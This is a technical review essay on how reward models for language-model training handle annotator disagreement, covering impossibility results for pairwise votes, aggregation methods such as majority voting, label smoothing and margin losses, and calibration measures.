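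Shirali and colleagues show that votes do not contain enough information to rank responses by average reward, even if people choose less consistently when they care less and their votes therefore reflect some of the strength of their preferences. The result covers any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the difference in reward, including Bradley-Terry, and it needs only two types of user and two responses. For example, under Bradley-Terry, if 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 3, A gets 52.6% of the votes, but the average margin favours B by 0.2. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.10 would split its votes the same way. An algorithm that ranks by average reward would have to put B first for the first population and A first for the second, from identical data.

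Their second impossibility result concerns disagreement directly. A natural measure of how divided people are on a pair would be the variance, across people, of the reward difference between the two responses. Without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as nearly all machine learning methods do, can estimate this variance reliably. The novel and the recipe show why, since the votes are equally close to even in both cases but only the novel divides people.

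These are worst cases, and ordinary training often does better. In a partly simulated test, Shirali and colleagues relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset with the choices of three invented types of user, one preferring long texts, one short and one mid-length. A standard reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs.

With more information about the annotators, the researchers could recover the average margin. Suppose that one user of each type labels every pair, that the types are equally common, and that each follows the Bradley-Terry model. The odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are then e raised to the sum of their margins. Training only on the unanimous pairs therefore recovers this sum, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average. In the same test, this method raised agreement to 93.9%. It is wasteful because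 it discards every pair on which the types disagree. The researchers also prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard those pairs too.

### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues found that a small change to the task can reveal what pairwise votes conceal. Each annotator looks at three responses instead of two and picks the best. Suppose that the choice follows the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a response with score r is chosen with probability proportional to e^r. Two of the populations that produced identical pairwise votes then come apart:

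| Population | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% rank A-B-C, 30% rank C-B-A | 66.6% | 4.7% | 28.7% |
| 40% rank A-B-C, 60% pick at random | 58.0% | 21.9% | 20.1% |

Both opposed groups rank B in the middle, so hardly anyone picks it, while people who choose at random pick it a third of the time.

The general result is a theorem from econometrics that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. With unlimited annotators, each making one choice among at least three responses, the whole distribution of tastes is identifiable if these conditions hold:

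- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the formula above.
- The distribution of the weights has finite moments that don't grow too quickly. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
- The responses that a person sees do not depend on that person's tastes.

The last condition is plausible when a company assigns prompts to annotators at random, but doubtful on a public website where people rate answers to their own questions. The linear reward is also a strong assumption, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open problem.

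They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user picked one phrase from a set of two or three. An algorithm then guessed each user's personality and trained a separate policy for each personality. With two phrases to choose from, the policies predicted the preferences of the opposed personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three phrases, accuracy was 58.4% for both, but for the third personality it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained on a large dataset with the true personalities reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed pair, so three-way choices helped but were far from solving the problem in practice. Part of the gain may also come from the extra information in each choice, since picking one phrase from three shows that the user prefers it to both of the others.

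Another way to identify tastes is to collect many comparisons from each person. Under the same linear model, a person's choice probabilities on a sufficiently varied set of pairs determine their weights. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which would be very large for a realistic reward model. Detecting a mirrored split takes much less data. The paper's proof that pairwise comparisons are insufficient covers only one comparison per user, although its abstract makes the claim for any finite amount of data per user. If each person compared A and B twice, people in the opposed halves would usually repeat their answers, while the coin-tossers would repeat theirs only half the time. Shirali and colleagues likewise find that they can estimate the variance once each label is linked to another by the same annotator.

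The theorem also assumes that people have tastes of a particular form and concerns what those tastes are, whereas Saravanan and colleagues ask whether a split reflects lasting tastes. Even three-way data can't answer that question with only one choice per person, because an annotator who always wants C and one who wants C only today make the same choice.

### Recovering several rankings from pooled votes

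Pairwise votes can still contain enough structure to recover a mixture of rankings if the rankings are not opposites and there are enough comparisons. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items. The models picked the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment for which the researchers also had human votes.

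They first tested a weaker condition than additivity. If a single ranking with independent noise explains the votes, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly every case, the models' answers broke this rule more than chance would explain. The 70/30 population would pass this test, however, because a mirrored minority breaks additivity but doesn't change the order of the vote shares. Its vote for A over C is 69.9%, which is still higher than the 68.1% for A over B and for B over C.

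They then fitted a mixture in which each component has its own Bradley-Terry scores and its own probability α of tossing a coin, so a component chooses the first item with probability α/2 + (1 − α)σ(d). A set of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, while five components have only 254 parameters, so there is plenty of data to constrain them. Three items give only three vote shares, fewer than the five parameters needed for even two components without coin tosses.

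To check the method, Chawla and colleagues generated data from known mixtures and tried to recover them. The estimated scores were almost perfect with one component. With five, they had a correlation of 0.95 with the true scores, and most of the error was in the smaller components. Recovery failed when there were many components with similar scores, and when coin tosses dominated. The simulated components ranged from unrelated to strongly similar, so the check did not include opposed ones. The method cannot recover opposed components, because a single component with α = 0.6 gives exactly the same votes as the 70/30 population. Because the method also favours explanations with few components, it would tend to report one ranking with a lot of coin tossing and omit the minority.

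On the human votes from the Moral Machine, the method found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors sparing law-abiding, high-status people at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third resembles neither. A single set of scores would hide this structure. In most of the tests on language models, the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking.

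But the weights are shares of votes, not necessarily of people, since everyone might follow the largest component's ranking 59% of the time. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons can look like several rankings.

Their own results include cases where the components are plainly not groups of people with different values. Most of the data came from language models, and it often took several components to explain a single model's answers. In the city task, two components of DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver as the third-largest city in the set, and the dominant component ranked it 41st. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, so all three components were wrong. If a developer found two such rankings in anonymous human votes, they could not tell from the votes alone whether the rankings came from two groups of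 people or from one group that was confused about Denver.

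## What trained reward models do with contested pairs

In theory, a pair that divides the population evenly gets a margin of zero. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score pairs on which real annotators had disagreed. The models usually picked a clear winner, with margins similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed. Annotators can therefore disagree about a pair whether its margin is large or small.

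### Two datasets with several labels per pair

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by four annotators, who could call the two responses tied or say that one was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators, who scored the responses separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

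They call a pair diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had a significant preference. The second condition excludes pairs where people disagreed but hardly cared. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24% are. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

A pair counts as diverging if even one of four annotators dissents, which can easily happen without any lasting difference between people. If all four independently chose A with a probability of 75%, they would disagree 68% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that, under forced choice, two different annotators disagree on a pair with probability (1 − μ²)/2, where μ is the average direction of opinion. This depends only on the pooled vote, so a high rate of disagreement doesn't show that the disagreement is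 persistent. Testing for persistence would require asking the same people again, and Zhang and colleagues describe only labels from different people.

Some of the disagreement might follow group lines. In MultiPref, two of the annotators on each pair were crowdworkers and two were experts who had passed a screening. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, and found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. This could reflect confident groups with different standards, but chance would also produce some cases. When four votes split two against two and expertise makes no difference, the two experts agree a third of the time. Jha doesn't report how the 9.2% compares with this baseline.

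Jha also found that the majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed on 48.1% of pairs written by the most closely matched language models, 50.3% of those in the middle and 51.4% of those written by the most unequal models. If votes split mainly because responses are close in quality, disagreement should be most common for the closely matched models. The evidence against that explanation is only suggestive, because the figures depend on a rule for breaking ties within each group and a strong model sometimes writes a weak response.

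### Why annotators disagreed

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
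| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The remaining two causes, refusals over a model's capabilities and a choice between complying and refusing, each accounted for 5% or less. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53.

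The three readers agreed moderately well about the causes. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gave credit for partial matches, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. The list partly supports this, because it shows that most diverging pairs involve something on which reasonable people could differ. But it doesn't show that any particular annotator had a stable opinion. Someone who picked the short answer about necklaces might always prefer short answers, or might have been tired that afternoon.

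Disagreement over a response that contains a mistake is also hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators may miss the mistake, or notice it and differ over how much it matters. The first is label noise, and the second may be persistent disagreement. Ambiguous prompts raise a similar problem, since two annotators with identical tastes can interpret the question differently.

### The margins on contested pairs

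Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained one version on each pair's majority label and another on every annotator's label separately, then tested both on 500 new pairs from the same dataset. They also tested Skywork, a larger public Bradley-Terry model, on MultiPref.

For each pair, they recorded the probability that the reward model gave to whichever response it scored higher. This probability is 0.5 when the margin is zero and can't be lower. The table shows its average for pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice (agreed preferences) and for pairs that most annotators called a tie (agreed ties).

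| Reward model | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |
| Majority labels, MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| All labels, MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Majority labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
| All labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |

Training on all the labels, which include dissenting votes, predictably reduced the margins, both on agreed preferences and on agreed ties. Zhang and colleagues report that the reward models still predicted differences on diverging pairs similar to those on agreed preferences.

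A reward model trained by regression to predict HelpSteer2 scores from majority labels gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a preference, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.34 on diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides, so the gap was larger where people disagreed more strongly.

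The last column of the table comes from a direct test of whether a small margin can identify a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs by margin size and treated those with the smallest margins as the most likely to be diverging. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group, counting ties as half. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

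Every reward model with a single score per response fell between 0.40 and 0.494. The lowest result came from Nemotron, a public model with 70 billion parameters that combines the Bradley-Terry loss with regression. It gave a contested pair a larger margin than a comparison pair about 60% of the time. Most of the results are too close to 0.5 to support Zhang and colleagues' description of them as slightly worse than random. If the test pairs had the same mix as the full datasets, only about 55 MultiPref pairs and 75 HelpSteer2 pairs had significant preferences on both sides, and the standard error would be roughly 0.04. The results do show that a small margin is useless for finding contested pairs in these datasets.

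The meaning of this result depends partly on the comparison group, which Zhang and colleagues call "high-agreement preferences". They don't state whether it includes agreed ties. If it doesn't, the reward models gave contested pairs margins as large as those on pairs with a clear favourite. If it does, the ties would lower the AUROC, because the detector would mark their small margins as contested. This may have happened with the regression model trained on majority labels. It had smaller gaps on strongly contested pairs than on agreed preferences (1.34 against 1.57), which would usually put the AUROC above 0.5, yet it scored 0.488. Ties in the comparison group could explain that, but so could a few very large gaps among the agreed preferences.

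The definition of a diverging pair also affects the result. A three-to-one vote counts as diverging, but the best-fitting margin for a population that votes this way is 1.10, not zero. Some agreed pairs are contested too, because a population split evenly between two responses would still produce four identical votes one time in eight. An ideal Bradley-Terry model would therefore score below 1, but it should still score above 0.5 because diverging pairs are closer to an even vote on average, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the trained models did so badly. Reward models that output a spread of scores did better than chance on the same test, which shows that some information about where people disagree was available.

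Indifference doesn't reliably produce a small margin either. On agreed ties, where most annotators declined to choose, Skywork's average probability was 0.76, which is what Bradley-Terry would predict for a 76/24 vote. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in reward models more generally. The best ones agree with annotated preferences on 94% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and are good at telling good responses from bad ones. But they give different scores to equally good responses, which should score the same.

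Language models that judge responses in words have a similar problem, even if they can declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested one with a widely used judging prompt. On MultiPref it named a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs, about as often as when annotators agreed on a preference (73.1%) and far more often than when they agreed on a tie (42.6%). When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, it favored compliance, choosing it 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

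### What training does to a split vote

Developers rarely train on raw votes alone. They may combine several labels into one, soften the labels, require a minimum gap between scores, or remove pairs that look unreliable. Each method suits a particular cause of disagreement, but developers usually have to choose one without knowing the cause.

The table shows how three of them change the best-fitting margin for a single pair, if the network can fit it perfectly.

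| Share for A | All labels | Majority of three | 10% label smoothing | Required gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 1.52 | 3.10 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, taking the majority vote is standard when a pair has several labels. Suppose three annotators each choose A with probability p. At least two of them choose A with probability p²(3 − 2p), so a 60% share becomes 64.8% and a 75% share becomes 84.4%. With five annotators, the 75% share becomes 89.6%. A reward model trained on these votes has larger margins because it learns to predict the majority's choice instead of an individual's.

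Majority voting is a good response to noise. If each annotator gets a calculation right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right more often than a single annotator. When annotators hold different opinions, majority voting discards the sincere judgments of the minority. When they are all indifferent and choose at random, the vote still produces a winner, and the stored label looks the same as one that all three firmly supported.

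The original votes may not show which of these happened. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts that three annotators classified as hateful, offensive or neither, and acknowledges that a two-to-one vote could come from one person misreading the post. It hypothesizes that reward models have the same problem with aggregation as the classifiers it tested.

Choosing one winner can also hide that people find several responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged each response. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so keeping only the winner would discard at least one response that most of its judges accepted. One example was the date of independence, for which people might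 accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Chua and colleagues interpret the extra responses as valid under different cultural or historical frames. The 79% figure doesn't establish this, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each response at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The study does show how much picking a single winner can exaggerate the gap between responses. Response C won on only 14 prompts and response A on 57, but majorities accepted C on 73 prompts and A on 79.

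Developers can instead keep the fraction of votes for each response as a soft label. For a pair with a fixed number of votes, this gives the same loss as training on every label separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express the disagreement in a soft label only by shrinking the margin. Minority votes then affect the margin again, but in the same way as errors or indifference.

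Ordinary training sets the target probability for the chosen response to 1. With 10% label smoothing, the target is 0.9, and the rejected response gets the other 0.1. If a share p of annotators prefer a response, its average target becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, the same as if a tenth of the labels had been flipped at random. The best-fitting margin for a unanimous vote is then 2.20, instead of infinite as it would be without smoothing.

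One can think of the 0.1 as an allowance for mistakes. Smoothing therefore suits noisy labels, especially when each pair has only one label and the network might otherwise become too confident in it. It doesn't undo the noise, though, because it shrinks margins that errors have already shrunk, whereas the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues enlarges them. When annotators are indifferent, smoothing helps keep accidental margins small. When they persistently disagree, it makes the same allowance for the novel chapter as for a sum that nobody disputes, so dissent is still treated as a uniform rate of error and contested pairs don't stand out.

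**Margin losses.** Some developers want the chosen response to win by at least a certain amount. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give the usual form of the loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − g)

The literature calls g a margin as well, but it is a required gap that the developer adds to the loss, not the difference that the reward model ends up with. Setting g to 1 for every pair pushes scores apart wherever the vote is uneven. For a share p, the best-fitting margin d satisfies

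p × σ(g − d) = (1 − p) × σ(g + d)

When p is 1/2, the solution is still d = 0, but a small lead can now produce a large margin. With g = 3, a 55/45 vote gives a margin of 1.55, which in an ordinary reward model would correspond to an 82/18 vote.

A fixed gap doesn't suit any of the three causes. It separates the rewards of two responses even when annotators don't care which is better, strengthens the effect of one-sided errors, and makes a narrow majority look decisive. Adaptive gaps, which are larger for stronger preferences, are more sensible. They suit indifference, because the gap can be close to zero when annotators report that they hardly care. But strong preferences don't imply agreement. Suppose that 55% of annotators find A significantly better, 45% find B significantly better, and the developer sets g to 3 for every significant preference. The required gap then raises the margin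 from 0.20 to 1.55, so the model appears more confident that A is better only because both sides feel strongly.

Chittepu and colleagues also describe a scaled version, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. This has the same effect as repeating strong preferences in the dataset. If 70% of annotators prefer A with a strength of 1 and 30% prefer B with a strength of 3, the weighted share for A is 44%, and B gets the higher score. A developer may want that result when the minority really has more at stake. However, annotators who agree on which response is better may still rate the strength of their preference differently, and those who exaggerate get more influence.

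The researchers' own method avoids ratings by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The score gap on the weaker preference then becomes the required gap for the stronger one. In their main experiment, one version classified test pairs more accurately than every alternative, by about 8 percentage points. The gain came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell somewhat. But the training data came from language model ratings treated as the true rewards, so the experiment had no disputes in which both sides were right.

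The required gap can come from the reward model's own confidence. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for role-playing characters, where quality is largely a matter of taste. The reward model can also generate text, and the gap is larger when the chosen response is easier for the model to predict than the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model at ranking preferences. No annotator supplies the strength of the preference, so the gap reflects the model's existing expectations of a good response. On a contested pair, this could reinforce whichever side is more familiar to the model.

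Developers can also filter out contested pairs. HelpSteer2's creators excluded pairs with high disagreement from the public release, which contained about 10,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the larger set of 12,000 because they wanted to study the excluded pairs.

Filtering suits label noise if the remaining labels are more reliable. When annotators are indifferent, it does little harm, but the reward model loses examples from which it could have learned to give equal scores. When they persistently disagree, filtering removes the evidence of their disagreement. The reward model must still score similar responses later, using only what it learned from pairs on which people agreed.

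Filtering by the reward model's own scores is riskier still. After its first round of training, *ChARM* adds the score gap to the confidence measure and sorts new pairs by the total. It puts pairs with a high total straight into the training set and treats the rest as low-quality data, which a language model rewrites, for instance by making the rejected response less fluent or removing its tone and actions. If annotators were divided over the original pair, the rewrite replaces it with one that is easy to judge. Small margins didn't identify contested pairs in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so such a filter may alter pairs that people agree on while leaving many disputed pairs in the training data as confident examples.

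### Where the margin comes from when a pair has one label

Most pairs have only one label, so developers usually have no split vote to combine, soften or remove. The margin then depends mostly on what the network learned from other pairs, which is probably the main reason a contested pair can get a large margin.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a blunt response and a gentle one. In 800 of them, a programmer has asked whether some code is correct, and annotators choose the blunt response 90% of the time. The other 200 are about novel chapters, and annotators are evenly divided. With one label per pair, blunt responses win about 720 comparisons in the first group and 100 in the second, or 82% overall. If the network has learned to recognise bluntness but doesn't treat fiction differently from code, it gives blunt responses a margin of about 1.52 on every pair. It therefore predicts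 that annotators will choose the blunt response about 82% of the time on the novel chapters, when they actually choose it half the time.

With enough examples, a good network would learn to separate fiction from code, and the margin on the novel chapters would fall towards zero. But the training loss gives it only a weak incentive to learn this. Predicting 82% on every pair, including the 200 novel chapters where 50% is correct, raises the average loss from 0.40 to about 0.47, and part of that increase comes from the code pairs, where 82% is too low. Other features can have the same effect as bluntness. Length, for example, might predict the winner across most of a dataset and then determine the scores of two pancake recipes that nobody can choose between.

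A reward model can also learn the wrong margins when the labels are perfect. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a toy example with eight prompts and eight possible responses, one of which was correct for each prompt. An ideal annotator compared the correct response with two randomly chosen alternatives, so the other five were never compared for that prompt. The reward model's scores were far from correct, which the researchers attribute to the missing comparisons and to disturbances in training. The labels contained no disagreement, noise or indifference, so none of these could explain the size of the margins.

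## What calibration does and does not show

A developer can check a reward model's margins by converting them into probabilities and comparing these with how people vote. The reward model is calibrated if the two match, so that among all the pairs for which it predicts 70% for A, about 70% of the labels favour A. A calibrated model's margins reliably predict how votes split, but they don't show why people are divided. A reward model that gives the recipe, the calculation and the novel a margin of zero is perfectly calibrated on all three, even though the votes are split for different reasons.

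### Measures of calibration

Developers commonly measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. They sort pairs into bins by predicted probability, measure the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of labels for A, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of pairs in its bin. A calibration plot graphs these two values for each bin, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

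A low ECE doesn't mean that the predictions are informative. Because the order of two responses is arbitrary, *RewardUQ* includes every comparison twice, the second time with the responses and the label reversed. On this data, a reward model that gave every response the same score would have an ECE of exactly zero, because it would predict 50% every time and exactly half the labels would favor the first response.

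Log loss and the Brier score penalise such predictions. Let q be the predicted probability of A, and let y be 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. Then

log loss = −log q if y = 1, and −log(1 − q) if y = 0

Brier score = (q − y)²

Bradley-Terry training minimises log loss, which is measured in nats. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so their averages are lowest only when the predicted probability q equals the true probability. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example where half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance. A constant prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that predicts the true probability in each case.

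### What a 50% prediction leaves out

A prediction of 50% has the same log loss, 0.693 nats per label, and the same Brier score, 0.25, for the recipe, the calculation and the novel. No prediction based on the text alone would do better on any of them. The cases differ in how much a model could improve its predictions by knowing who the annotator is.

For the novel, a model that knew whether the annotator was in the blunt or the gentle half could predict that half's favourite with 99% probability, for a log loss of only 0.01 nats per label. Knowing the annotator would not improve predictions for the recipe, since everyone picks arbitrarily, or for the calculation, if all the annotators are guessing. The table compares the lowest possible log loss with and without this knowledge, and includes two of the populations that produce a 70/30 vote.

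| Population | Annotator unknown | Annotator known | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe: nobody has a preference | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Calculation: everybody guesses | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Novel: two firm halves | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 0.611 | 0.416 | 0.195 |

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the expected loss of any prediction into four parts:

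expected loss = miscalibration + grouping loss + chance heterogeneity + intrinsic noise

Miscalibration is the part of a model's error that comes from predictions not matching observed frequencies. Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022), which estimates this loss for neural networks, describes it as variation of the true probabilities around their average. Chance heterogeneity comes from things that affect the outcome but are not in the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Intrinsic noise would remain even if the input included them.

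The loss is entirely chance heterogeneity for the novel and entirely intrinsic noise for the recipe. Under log loss, chance heterogeneity equals the mutual information between the label and the missing facts, which is the saving in the table. Under the Brier score, it is the variance between annotators in their probability of choosing A. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, that probability is (1 + l)/2 for an annotator with lean l, so the Brier saving is τ/4, where τ is persistent disagreement. A developer could therefore calculate τ from the saving, but would need to know who gave each label to measure it.

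The saving can be positive even when annotators don't have opposed preferences. In the last row of the table it is 0.195 although nobody prefers B, because some annotators prefer A and others have no preference. It would also be positive if some annotators worked through the calculation and the rest guessed.

### Population, group and individual calibration

Calibration is always relative to some set of labels. A reward model is calibrated to the population if its predictions match the votes of everyone together, within groups if they match the votes of each group separately, and individually if they match the votes of each person. A model that is calibrated within every group is also calibrated to the population, but the reverse doesn't hold. On the novel chapter, a prediction of 50% matches the population's votes exactly, even though it is 50 percentage points off for every person.

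Checking calibration within groups helps only if preferences differ between the groups. If half of the young annotators and half of the older ones want bluntness, a 50% prediction is calibrated in both groups, so a check by age doesn't reveal the disagreement. The developer would also have to put the blunt response first in every pair. If the data contains every comparison in both orders, a 50% prediction passes the check even among people who all want bluntness, because the reversed copies cancel their preference.

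Most preference datasets can't support such checks. Jha looked for datasets in which two groups had labelled the same pairs and found few. PRISM records who gave each rating, but no two annotators rate the same item. HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator identities. MultiPref can be used to compare crowdworkers with experts across the dataset, but two labels from each group give only a very rough estimate of that group's opinion on any one pair.

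A pooled calibration plot can also hide differences that are visible in the text. In the earlier example of code and novel chapters, the reward model predicts 82% for the blunt response on every pair, although the true shares are 90% for code and 50% for novels. Since 82% is the overall share, the model's only point on the plot lies on the diagonal. Its Brier score is still 0.026 higher than if it predicted the true share for each kind of pair, and all of that increase is grouping loss.

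Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident models, can't help with either problem. It divides every margin by one number T, which the developer fits on separate data, so zero margins stay at zero and equal margins stay equal. More generally, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that any correction that uses only the model's output can reduce miscalibration but not the other parts of the loss. Temperature scaling also doesn't change the ranking of pairs by margin size, so it could not have improved the detection of contested pairs in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

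*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger standard. Its example is a model that predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The X-rays that receive this prediction could all be ambiguous, or they could be a mixture of clear cases that the model can't tell apart. The model is calibrated either way, and one label per X-ray can't show which is true. If two doctors label each X-ray, they always agree on the clear cases but agree only half the time on the ambiguous ones. Higher-order calibration requires the model to predict a distribution of probabilities, such as "half of these are at 0% and half at 100%", that matches the true distribution among the cases that receive that prediction.

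Two labels per pair would identify the 1,000 calculations discussed earlier, where careful annotators agree on every answer but the network can't do the arithmetic. They would not distinguish the novel from the recipe, because the theory treats each label as an independent draw from the pooled distribution, so two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time on both. Higher-order calibration therefore separates a model's ignorance about the text from a real split in the votes, but does not show what caused the split.

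### Calibration to majority labels

A reward model trained and tested on majority labels may not even be calibrated to the population. If 75% of people prefer A, the majority of three annotators will choose A 84.4% of the time, so a model calibrated to majority labels overestimates the chance that the next person chooses A by about nine percentage points.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that temperature scaling can worsen calibration against individual annotators' labels. They trained a small network on synthetic data with three classes. In one region, annotators would choose one class 70% of the time and another 30%, but the majority label was always the same. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but increased the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted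 temperature was 0.62, which enlarged the network's scores when it should have shrunk them.

The remedy is to fit the temperature to individual labels. Across four benchmarks of image and text classification, a single randomly drawn annotation per example worked as well as the full distribution of labels. This shows that population calibration depends little on why annotators disagree, since one anonymous label per example contains no information about whether an annotator would give the same label again. Tao and colleagues call genuine disagreement irreducible uncertainty. It is irreducible for a model that sees only the example, but for the novel chapter, knowing the annotator would remove all of it.

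Calibrating to individual labels can also provide most of the benefit of training on them. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), five annotators rated the severity of cyberbullying in each comment. After calibration, training on the annotators' labels improved the Brier score by only about 0.006 over label smoothing. Even a perfect model would have scored 0.069, because five labels give only a rough estimate of the wider distribution of ratings.

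### Ensembles that match the vote

A set of reward functions can represent disagreement directly, with some functions preferring A and others B. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, ask for a weighted set, or ensemble, that reproduces the vote on every pair. Let p(A, B) be the share of annotators who prefer A, and let s(A, B) be the combined weight of the reward functions that score A above B. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

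average of (s(A, B) − p(A, B))² ≤ ε

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses that a base policy generates. On a 70/30 pair, a single reward function has an error of at least 0.09, because it must put all the weight on one side. Three equally weighted functions, two of which prefer A, have an error of only 0.001.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, is always enough, so 25 can achieve ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. They prove this by drawing k annotators at random and using their reward functions as the ensemble. The share who prefer A has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all possible draws is therefore no larger than 1/(4k), so at least one draw must do as well. But nobody can observe annotators' reward functions, so the proof doesn't provide a way to build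 the ensemble.

Finding an ensemble that matches the votes exactly is hard, even with one prompt, m possible responses and the true vote share on every pair. Such an ensemble always exists with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions (46 for ten responses), but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time. Such an algorithm could be used to determine which sets of vote shares a mixture of rankings can produce, and this would be enough to solve the NP-hard problem of ordering a network's nodes so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

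An ensemble might match the votes while containing some reward functions that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers without losing much calibration, but their result guarantees little when the data is heavily contested. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so any single reward function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. To guarantee that outliers have at most half the weight, the theorem counts a function as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators more than three times as often as the best possible function. In MultiPref, that would mean disagreeing more than 100% of the time, so no function can count as an outlier.

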